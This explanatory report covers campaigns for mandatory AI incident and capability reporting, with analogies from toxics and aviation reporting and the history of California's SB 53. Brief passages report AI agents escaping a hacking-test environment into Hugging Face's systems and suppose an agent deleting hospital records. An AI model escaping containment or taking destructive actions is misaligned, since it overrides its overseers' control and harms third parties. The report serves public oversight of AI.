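# Civil-society campaigns to make AI developers report incidents and capabilities to public bodies

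## What are AI developers asked to report, to whom, and who is asking?

AI reporting duties are legal obligations on the firms that build AI systems to give certain information to a public body, whether or not the public may see it. The information covers incidents in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, the amount of computation used to train a model, and a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Developers hold nearly all of this information because they keep the logs, pay for the computing, and test and use their models before anyone outside the firm can. Since the early 2020s, a loose collection of advocacy groups and research institutes in the United States, Britain and the European Union has pressed governments to make firms report some of it. The European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's SB 53 (2025) both contain such duties.

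### Incidents, computation and capabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes the control of its developer or user. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026).

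A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they would usually leave the case out because a built-in safeguard worked. A regulator might want such cases reported, since a safeguard that activates every week is worth knowing about. But a definition broad enough to include these early warnings also overwhelms an agency with trivial reports.

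Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. American rules repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26, which ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take a little under four months to reach. A report can be as short as a firm telling an agency that it has begun a training run above the threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required reports on such models, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. The number of operations is a crude guide to what a model will be able to do, but a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when there is no model to test.

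A capability disclosure describes what a model can do that could be dangerous and how the developer tested it. For example, if a firm found before release that its new model could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, it would report that result to the agency and describe the tests. Kolt and colleagues also propose that firms report evidence of deception, biological capabilities and power-seeking.

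Incidents often affect people who may talk about them, while a training run or an unpublished test result can go unnoticed outside the firm. Firms do publish some of this information in the "system cards" that accompany new models, but without a duty to report it, they choose when to publish and in how much detail.

### Confidential reports, published reports and registers

An agency that receives a report in confidence can ask questions, warn others or open an investigation. Outsiders get statistics at best, so a journalist cannot check the firm's account against other evidence, and a campaigner cannot tell whether the agency acted on the report.

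Some reasons for secrecy go beyond self-interest. Others could use a precise account of how a model helped with a break-in as instructions. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop list this danger in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), along with the commercial sensitivity of data on who uses a model and for what. They also warn that in other industries, full confidentiality has let conflicts emerge between commercial activity and public safety.

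Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report details of a model's design, data and current training runs only to government. Incidents, near misses and test results would also go to independent experts and to other developers that file reports themselves. The general public would receive none of these reports. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors were on staff, so the proposal partly reflects an AI developer's view of how reporting should work.

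A published report lets anyone compare the firm's account with later events or their own tests, and hold the firm to it in court or in the press. Knowing this, the firm may include less detail. Under SB 53, developers send confidential incident reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and publish documents on how they manage risk.

A register is an official list, usually public, in which firms or agencies must enter their AI systems. An entry typically has a few fixed fields, such as the system's developer, operator and purpose. With a good register, someone who has been refused a benefit can check whether the office that refused it uses AI for such claims, and a researcher can see who is missing from the list. Entries do not show recent failures. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register them in a public database before deployment.

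The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which came out of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, recommends a public register of deployments in high-stakes fields. For the most powerful models, it would also require developers to document their own internal use, including before release, and show the records to regulators in confidence. It argues that dangerous behaviour often appears first during internal use.

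### Collections built from the news

Researchers began to collect incidents before any of these duties applied. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, set out to model on aviation's accident records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, dates the start of the work to late 2018. The database's editors gather news stories, court filings and other public documents, and merge those about the same event into one numbered entry. They record allegations without judging whether they are true. By mid-November 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1828.

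The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, automates the job. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and picks out events involving AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. In autumn 2026 the monitor held about 18,600 entries, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Different sorting rules probably explain much of the gap. For example, one of the monitor's entries for October 2026 covers a warning by IMF and OECD officials that AI might widen inequality, which is not an accident or near miss in the ordinary sense.

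Both collections depend on somebody disclosing an incident first. The editors date the Hugging Face break-in to about 11 July 2026, but Hugging Face did not disclose it until 16 July, and OpenAI did not say the agents were its own until 21 July. The editors had nothing to enter before the first disclosure and could not have confidently named the developer before the second. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder or kept quiet, there might be no entry. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* accordingly tells readers to treat the database's contents as representative of "public incidents" only.

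Collections of this kind therefore cannot include near misses inside a laboratory, or most internal use, unless somebody discloses them. They also do not track training compute or dangerous capabilities, which are not events with victims.

The counts are also poor evidence of trends. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026, including 27 on scams and impersonation and 11 on AI agents and cybersecurity. It includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton, an editor of the database, chose to work back through the local press. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Journalists' interests also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that some themes are gaining a larger share of coverage while others are losing share. MIT's tracker does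 not provide an independent check, because it reclassifies reports from the AI Incident Database, according to *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

The database's editors tried to get the firms' side by accepting official responses from developers and deployers, a practice they took from cybersecurity. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports then in the database, describes the attempt as unsuccessful so far, with very few responses on record.

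### Two early American proposals

In 2024 two American organisations proposed that government should do the collecting, and they disagreed on whether to compel anyone.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting of AI incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* defines mandatory reports as those that regulations require of organisations, voluntary reports as those that individuals and groups may send under clear guidelines, and citizen reports as those that come from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Under these definitions, the AI Incident Database is citizen reporting. CSET also recommended a common classification for all three types and an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents, much as accident boards do in transport.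 Its main evidence against relying on voluntary reporting alone came from health care, where such reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, published a proposal for voluntary reporting. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asks Congress to set up a reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for $10–25 million a year. Firms, researchers and members of the public could all report to it, including on dangerous capabilities that had not yet hurt anyone. Only government agencies would see sensitive details of a system, and the public would see a less detailed version of the data. Contributors could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff, and might get earlier or fuller access to the data in return for reporting. The paper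 suggests NIST partly because it is not an enforcement agency and has good relations with industry.

Developers' silence in the AI Incident Database is only limited evidence against a purely voluntary scheme, because the database could not offer firms confidentiality or credit with a regulator. The hub would have offered confidentiality and perhaps credit as well. Stein and colleagues identify a problem that confidentiality does not solve. Under a voluntary scheme, firms on good terms with government may supply most of the information, which skews the picture. They expect a legal requirement to bring broader coverage, provided that officials know enough to ask for the right things.

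### The groups that ask

AI safety groups worry mainly about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developer cannot control. Incident reports and capability disclosures matter most to these groups. They include Encode, which began as a youth organisation, and the Secure AI Project, a small policy group that works on legislation. Thomas Woodside, one of the Secure AI Project's founders, co-wrote the Kolt paper while at CSET.

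Other American campaigners came to AI from other causes. Economic Security California Action works on household incomes and the power of large companies. Common Sense Media reviews films, apps and AI products for parents, and lobbies on children's safety. In Europe, digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi, a Brussels-based network), Access Now and AlgorithmWatch largely led the campaigning. They are concerned about police forces, welfare offices and employers that use AI on people who have no say in it, and a public register addresses that concern better than a confidential report on a laboratory accident.

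Research institutes such as CSET mostly draft proposals. Two of the Kolt paper's authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Oxford University. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks, writes proposals and has also campaigned for incident reporting in Britain. The Future Society also combines research with open advocacy and coalition-building.

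These groups do not all want the same thing. The Future Society recommends compulsory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary reporting for near misses. McGregor wants governments to start with security incidents alone, because a public record of harms exposes powerful firms to lawsuits and is much harder to win politically. He still wants official figures eventually, and argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without them the public will blame even the most responsible company for what the least responsible one does.

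Philanthropy pays for a good deal of this work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, provided the money to start CSET and has supported GovAI. It also recommended $100,000 for the non-profit behind the AI Incident Database, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD's monitor. Upkeep is harder to finance than new projects. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and invites sponsorship from firms that sell compliance services, in exchange for early access to data and a say in the database's development. Such sponsors have a commercial interest in incidents getting attention, which is relevant when they cite the database's figures.

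### Statute, executive action and the tools of a campaign

A campaign can seek a reporting duty from a legislature or from the executive. A statute takes longer and needs a majority, and opponents have many chances to weaken it. But it can carry penalties, and it stays in force until another law displaces it. Executive action is quicker because a president can issue an order or an agency can use its existing powers. Biden's order imposed a reporting requirement on developers without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Governments have also accepted promises in place of rules. Several leading developers promised the Biden administration that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, but the promise was not legally binding.

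Campaigners mostly use the same tools as any other lobby. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means it brings the idea, and often the text, to a legislator and then helps find witnesses and supporters. Elsewhere, groups offer model text less formally, and definitions spread easily this way. The Federation of American Scientists' memo, for example, took its definition of "incident" directly from the OECD. Coalition letters show a legislator that organisations with little else in common want the same clause. Agencies usually invite comments when they draft guidance, and a response can change a deadline or definition that few voters will hear about. After a law takes effect, a group can complain to the enforcing authority if a firm appears to have withheld information.

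Publicity after an event such as a break-in is probably the strongest of these tools, but it is also the one campaigners control least, because they can't choose when an event happens. They can have a bill ready when one does, and tell reporters what the firm would have had to disclose under it. Publicity also makes the campaigners' influence hard to measure, because a legislator who votes for a reporting duty a month after a scandal may have read the coalition's letter or only the headlines.

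## Why would a firm withhold, and what has made firms report in other industries?

A firm that reports an incident bears most of the burden, while much of the benefit goes to others. Rival developers learn what to guard against, and possible victims get a warning. Other industries have faced the same problem for decades, and some have persuaded or compelled people to report.

### What a report can cost

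An incident report is a firm's own account of what went wrong, which makes it useful evidence for anyone who sues. Suppose a developer tells an agency that its AI agent deleted a hospital's records after engineers had switched off a safeguard. The hospital's lawyers will want that report, and they may get it unless the law protects it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares nine safety-critical industries and finds that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. It cites a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits.

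Fear of lawsuits also affects what a firm writes down. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves less to report. Kolt and colleagues have a similar worry about capability disclosures, that some developers may test less rigorously if they must hand over the results of their safety tests. A duty to report results is therefore weak unless the firm also has a duty to run the tests.

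Competitors can learn from a report too. A description of a training run reveals the firm's computing power and perhaps its preferred methods. Even a bare warning that a model can find unknown software flaws reveals that the firm's approach works. Kolt and colleagues add that a developer may refuse to take such risks unless it is assured that its competitors will too. If they disclose less than it does, it may look more dangerous than they do.

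Customers and investors also give firms reasons to withhold. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may drop the one that has admitted its agents got into somebody else's network, even if the other supplier had the same problem and said nothing. A firm raising money has a reason to delay bad news until the deal closes.

A report may also lead to tighter regulation. An agency that learns that a model can write working cyberattacks may press the developer to delay the model's release, and legislators who hear of several such models have better grounds for a stricter law. A firm that lobbies against regulation therefore has a reason to withhold reports that would be evidence for it.

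### Why silence does not force disclosure

An argument from economics suggests that firms should disclose anyway. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate versions of it in 1981. If buyers know that a seller has information about its product, and the seller can prove what it says, buyers should treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller is better off disclosing what it knows.

Suppose five developers had zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents last year. Customers know that each firm has counted its incidents and that none can lie about the number, but they do not know which firm had how many. If all five stay silent, customers assume each had the average, two. The firms with zero and one gain by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that the silent firms had two, three or four incidents, an average of three, so the firm with two publishes as well. The average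 for the remaining pair is 3.5, so the firm with three publishes. Customers can then infer that the one silent firm had four.

This works only if publishing costs little, if customers can trust or check what a firm publishes, and if they know that there is something to disclose. Customers often don't know that an AI incident has happened. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that when investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have none.

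Suppose one of twenty developers has a model escape from a test in a given year. If none of them reports anything, customers should put the chance that a particular firm had an escape at 5%. The firm that had one can stay silent and live with that mild suspicion, or it can report and confirm it. The other nineteen could announce that they had no escapes, but the twentieth could say the same, and customers could not tell which firm was lying.

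The argument works somewhat better for capability disclosures. Anyone who knows that developers usually test whether their models could help with biological weapons can ask why a system card does not mention the subject. However, outsiders do not know how many tests the firm ran or which results it left out. A legal duty to report helps because it makes it an offence to claim falsely that there is nothing to report, but it will deter a firm only if somebody might discover that the claim is false.

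### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a developer knows of an incident that the law requires it to report. Let R be what reporting would cost the firm, and p the chance that somebody finds out if it stays silent. Let F be the fine in that case, and L everything else the firm would lose once people knew that it had hidden the incident, such as contracts and investors' trust. A firm that cares only about money reports if

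R < p(F + L)

which is the same as saying that p must exceed R/(F + L). The figures below are invented.

| Cost of reporting (R) | Fine (F) | Further loss (L) | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery (p) exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $1m | $100m | about 20% |
| $20m | $10m | $100m | about 18% |
| $20m | $1m | $0 | no chance is high enough |
| $10m | $1m | $100m | about 10% |

Raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million hardly changes the firm's decision. If the firm would lose nothing but the fine, a $1 million fine, the most SB 53 allows per violation, would not persuade it to report even if discovery were certain, because it would lose $20 million by reporting. If the firm saw a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. So at the fines legislators usually set, the chance of discovery and the damage from exposure matter much more than the fine.

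Halving the cost of reporting has the same effect as doubling both the fine and the further loss. Confidentiality is one way to lower that cost, since customers and rivals never see the report. But it may also lower the further loss if the agency doesn't disclose that it caught a firm hiding an incident.

The formula leaves out a lot. A firm can only guess at p, and the executive who decides may have more to fear than the firm, such as prosecution. The fine and the further loss are also connected, because customers may first learn from a public fine that the firm hid something. The further loss can be very large. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after the company gave an incomplete account of a crash.

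### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim looked at nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare in the United States. They chose industries with well-established reporting, so their comparison is a better guide to how working systems operate than to whether a new one will succeed. They also did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs.

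A reporting system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold firms responsible for harm, but it seldom does both, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Most industries therefore run several systems side by side.

Compulsory reporting usually covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. The threshold must be clear, because firms take advantage of vague ones. When American road-safety rules did not make clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the problems were defects or were related to safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for exactly the issues the regulator had identified. Similarly, some states' data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%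 in states that closed this loophole, according to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. A threshold that is too low, however, can overwhelm the agency with trivial reports.

Wei and Heim suggest that a firm file a short first report soon after it discovers a severe AI incident, which it can correct and extend later. The agency could then decide quickly whether to respond, and the firm would not have to finish its investigation before reporting.

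Near misses are much more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If the proportions are similar for AI developers, a law that covers only actual harm would miss most of the incidents an agency could learn from. Near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary, and Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

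Whether a system should hide the reporter's identity depends on who is reporting. Anonymity helps an employee who fears being fired. Companies seldom get anonymity, because under most mandatory systems at least the agency knows which firm filed the report.

Regulators usually receive the compulsory reports, because they can inspect or penalise firms. Agencies without such powers tend to run the voluntary systems, and people trust them more for that reason. Regulators can also have their own motive for not wanting reports, since a high number of accidents under their supervision may reflect badly on them.

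Firms are rarely the only ones who know about an incident. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe how American aviation counts collisions between aircraft and wildlife. About 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft reach the official database, most of them through one central system, though at least ten others contribute. Air-traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. AI incidents could likewise be reported by cloud providers, business customers and the people whose systems an agent enters. Adding channels raises p in the calculation above, because others may report what a developer withholds. But too many overlapping duties make the information hard to combine. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements.

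### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas, over the surrounding city. Environmental Protection's *Community right-to-know* (1999) reports that more than 2,000 people died and over 170,000 were injured, though later estimates of the deaths are much higher. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that also used the gas at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. That plant had a less serious leak in 1985.

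American campaigners had been asking for information about dangerous chemicals for years. According to a history of the law on MapCruzin, an environmental data site, a grassroots movement had already won numerous state and local laws giving workers and residents a right to that information, but it took the Bhopal disaster to push Congress into acting. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* describes environmental and public-interest groups around the country stepping up their demands for data on what factories released "beyond the fence line". When the disaster came, campaigners could point to local laws that were already working. It is doubtful that Congress would have acted on the campaign alone, since it had not done so before.

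The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act followed in 1986. It requires businesses to tell state and local authorities which hazardous chemicals they store, and where. Factories must also estimate each year how much of each listed chemical they have released or sent elsewhere as waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these estimates, factory by factory, as the Toxics Release Inventory. *Right to Know*, an essay on the website of the risk consultant Peter Sandman, points out that this best-known part of the law has little to do with emergencies, since it covers routine pollution rather than accidents like the one in Bhopal.

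The law sets no limit on what a factory may release, yet reported releases fell steeply. *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* (Fung and O'Rourke, 2000) reports that releases of the roughly 330 chemicals on the list throughout fell by 45%, or 1.3 billion pounds a year, between 1988 and 1995. The programme cost the EPA only about $23 million a year. The decline seems to have continued. ISHN's *Air pollution from some industrial facilities is way down* (2017) cites an EPA figure showing that releases to air fell by 56% between 2005 and 2015.

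Fung and O'Rourke argue that the inventory worked by letting people compare factories. Local groups and journalists could pick out the worst polluters, and firms cut their releases to stay out of that group. Some managers also saw for the first time how much material they were wasting. But the Chemical Manufacturers' Association opposed the scheme at almost every turn, and sued the EPA in 1994 when the agency added some 300 chemicals to the list.

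It is harder to say how much of the fall was real. Fung and O'Rourke note that the EPA inspected only about 3% of firms a year, and that up to a third of the factories that should have reported did not comply. Some reductions existed only on paper. Firms could, for example, relabel on-site recycling as "in-process recovery" and report less waste without changing anything in the factory. Other environmental laws covered many of the same chemicals and may have caused part of the real decline.

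De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared firms' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. They found that the large drops firms reported did not always come with similar drops in the concentrations the monitors measured. This does not prove that the firms were wrong, because a monitor also picks up chemicals from sources that do not have to report.

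Their second test looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of natural data, about 30% of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce it. Where first digits in the monitor readings became steadily less common from 1 to 9, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the same in the factories' reports. The reports on lead and nitric acid did not show this pattern, which suggests that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot show whether anybody cheated or how far off the figures were. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of test in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that the lead figures seem to have improved since.

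Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a report. A Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, greatly overstated how much chromium it released into the air, and the wrong figures stayed in a public database for four years. The American newsroom ProPublica found that the plant had reported releasing 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds in 2016, up from 164 pounds the year before, and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Boeing had counted the chromium it bought and forgotten that most of it ended up on aircraft or in filters. Some chromium compounds cause cancer, and several primary schools stood downwind. EPA staff once asked the plant about its data but accepted its answer that they were correct.

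ProPublica then contacted the 200 factories that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk, and 29% of the 109 that replied admitted errors. Firms are more willing to admit overstating their pollution than understating it, so this share is weak evidence of how common hidden releases are. EPA's *2019 TRI National Analysis* (2021) reports more than 3,400 enforcement actions since the programme began, but ProPublica found that the agency's penalties are almost always for failing to report, not for reporting a wrong figure. Most factories estimate their releases rather than measure them, so a wrong figure is hard to prove.

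The 1986 law did not stop firms from withholding information in an emergency either. By 2008 Bayer CropScience owned the plant in Institute, and an explosion there that year happened close to a tank that held 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate. The Center for Effective Government's *Lessons of Bhopal* quotes a congressional investigation's conclusion that the company kept critical information from emergency responders and misled the public.

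The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer model for reporting training compute than for reporting AI incidents. Every developer can state its training compute in the same unit, although a large total harms nobody by itself and so gives the public less reason to press a firm than a figure for lead in the air. Incidents have no common unit, and a firm that reports none may have safe models or poor monitoring. Independent checks are also harder, because nobody outside a laboratory can detect that a model got out of a test unless it reaches somebody else's computers. De Marchi and Hamilton could compare factories' reports with readings from monitors outside. The people at risk from a model may also live anywhere, unlike a factory's neighbours, who can organise against it.

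### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

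The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up its own reporting programme in May 1975, with little success. Pilots had reason to be wary of it, because the FAA could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

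Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else may report a hazard or mistake to NASA, including their own. In return the FAA offers limited immunity. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms. The FAA may still find that a person broke the rules, but it will neither fine them nor suspend their licence if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to do the job,
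- the FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years, and
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. The person's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form, and NASA sends this strip back as proof of filing. Staff may call with questions before returning it, and they later destroy the original report. The anonymised version goes into a database that anyone can search. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts the organisation that can fix it.

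The scheme works mainly by making R in the earlier formula small. A pilot who mistakenly strays from an assigned altitude loses little by reporting it and gains protection in case a controller noticed, so filing makes sense even if discovery is unlikely.

People use the system heavily. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records 1,464 reports and 130 alerts in the first quarter of operation. By 2023 NASA was receiving 8,841 reports a month. In April 2026 it said it had received over 2.3 million in total and usually received more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 that February. Slightly over half of those came from airline and air-taxi pilots.

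These numbers show that people trust the system and probably also that they value the immunity. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, but it credits the reports with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of a flight. But because reports are confidential, NASA cannot ask the pilot further questions once it has returned the strip, and a reader of the database cannot check the story with the airline.

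Proposals for voluntary AI reporting often take this system as their model, but Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer. It has not transferred well to American railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme for close calls, with reports also going to NASA. Despite NASA's reputation and a promise of confidentiality, only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

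AI differs from aviation in ways that make this even harder. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it can take away their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and they fear their employer more than any agency. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers, and the FAA's kind of immunity doesn't protect against either. Removing names also protects one pilot among many thousands much better than it protects a firm with only a few rivals, since experts could often recognise a developer from a description of its model.

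The airlines also had less to lose by sharing. Any of them could have flown into the same mountain, and a warning about it revealed no trade secrets. An AI developer may be unable to explain an incident without describing how it trained the model, which developers have been reluctant to do. In aviation, labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Wei and Heim caution that close cooperation between developers and an agency could lead the agency to serve the industry.

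Aviation relies on mandatory reporting rather than goodwill for its worst events. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and the immunity does not cover accidents.

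## How did campaigners win California's reporting law, and what did they give up?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a much stricter bill by the same senator. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first American state with a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. Campaigners won a legal duty to report incidents, but the law's definition of "incident" leaves out most early warnings.

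### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025, summarises the earlier bill. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down, take reasonable measures against critical harm, and use an outside auditor. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules on which models were covered.

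If a model caused death, injury or property damage, its developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million and then $60 million. Reporting was a small part of the bill. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General about a safety incident, including some that raised the risk of serious harm without causing any.

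Explaining his veto, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and did not rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was going. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that California should leave the matter to the federal government.

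Other accounts give more political reasons for the veto. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes it to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying, though the group had supported the bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says Nancy Pelosi and other prominent California politicians were nervous about crossing big technology companies.

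### The governor's experts

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a working group to advise on rules for advanced models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and on 17 June released a final report that did not endorse any bill.

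The report's motto was "trust, but verify". The group reasoned that developers know more than anyone about their models' risks, and compared their position with that of the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer. It recommended that developers publish how they assess risk, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. It also proposed a reporting system much like the one CSET had suggested in 2024, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. The group wanted outside experts to assess the models to verify what firms disclosed.

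Some of its advice conflicted with the bills that campaigners favoured. The group thought training compute worked best as an easy first filter for choosing which firms to examine more closely. It advised against thresholds based on a firm's size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model.

The report was still very useful to campaigners. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and now they could quote experts he had picked.

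### How SB 53 became a reporting bill

SB 53 already existed by then, but it contained no reporting duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a two-part bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, this time with the Secure AI Project. The committee received no opposition by its deadline. The Senate later passed the bill 37–0, but the vote does not show support for incident reporting because the text did not include it.

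On 9 July, three weeks after the working group's report, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. In his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he traced the new provisions to the working group and promised to keep refining them with "all stakeholders".

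In its own announcement the same day, Encode AI (2025) presented the bill as turning promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law, which made it harder for those firms to call the duties unworkable. Encode also gathered endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and from Common Sense Media. The timing was good because the US Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Encode claims to have been "instrumental" in rallying opposition to that ban, through five open letters representing more than 150 organisations. The letters are evidence of effort, but the 99–1 vote suggests that many senators had other reasons to drop the ban.

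The bill then got stronger. At a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed amendments that Wiener accepted. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for that hearing, sets them out. They added

- a 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives in imminent danger,
- a duty to report when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds its developer had set,
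- yearly independent audits from 2030,
- penalties of up to $10 million, and
- a yearly public summary of the incidents reported.

The staff justified much of this with the working group's report. They also noted that New York's legislature had passed a bill with audits and a 72-hour deadline. The analysis does not show that the sponsors had asked for these additions, so some of the provisions dropped in September came from the committee rather than the campaign.

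### Supporters and opponents

The September analysis lists 56 supporters, with Encode appearing under three names. The list includes AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, the state's federation of labour unions, the Service Employees International Union's California branch, privacy groups and several parents' organisations. Some supporters had a more direct interest. The University of California, for example, stood to host CalCompute.

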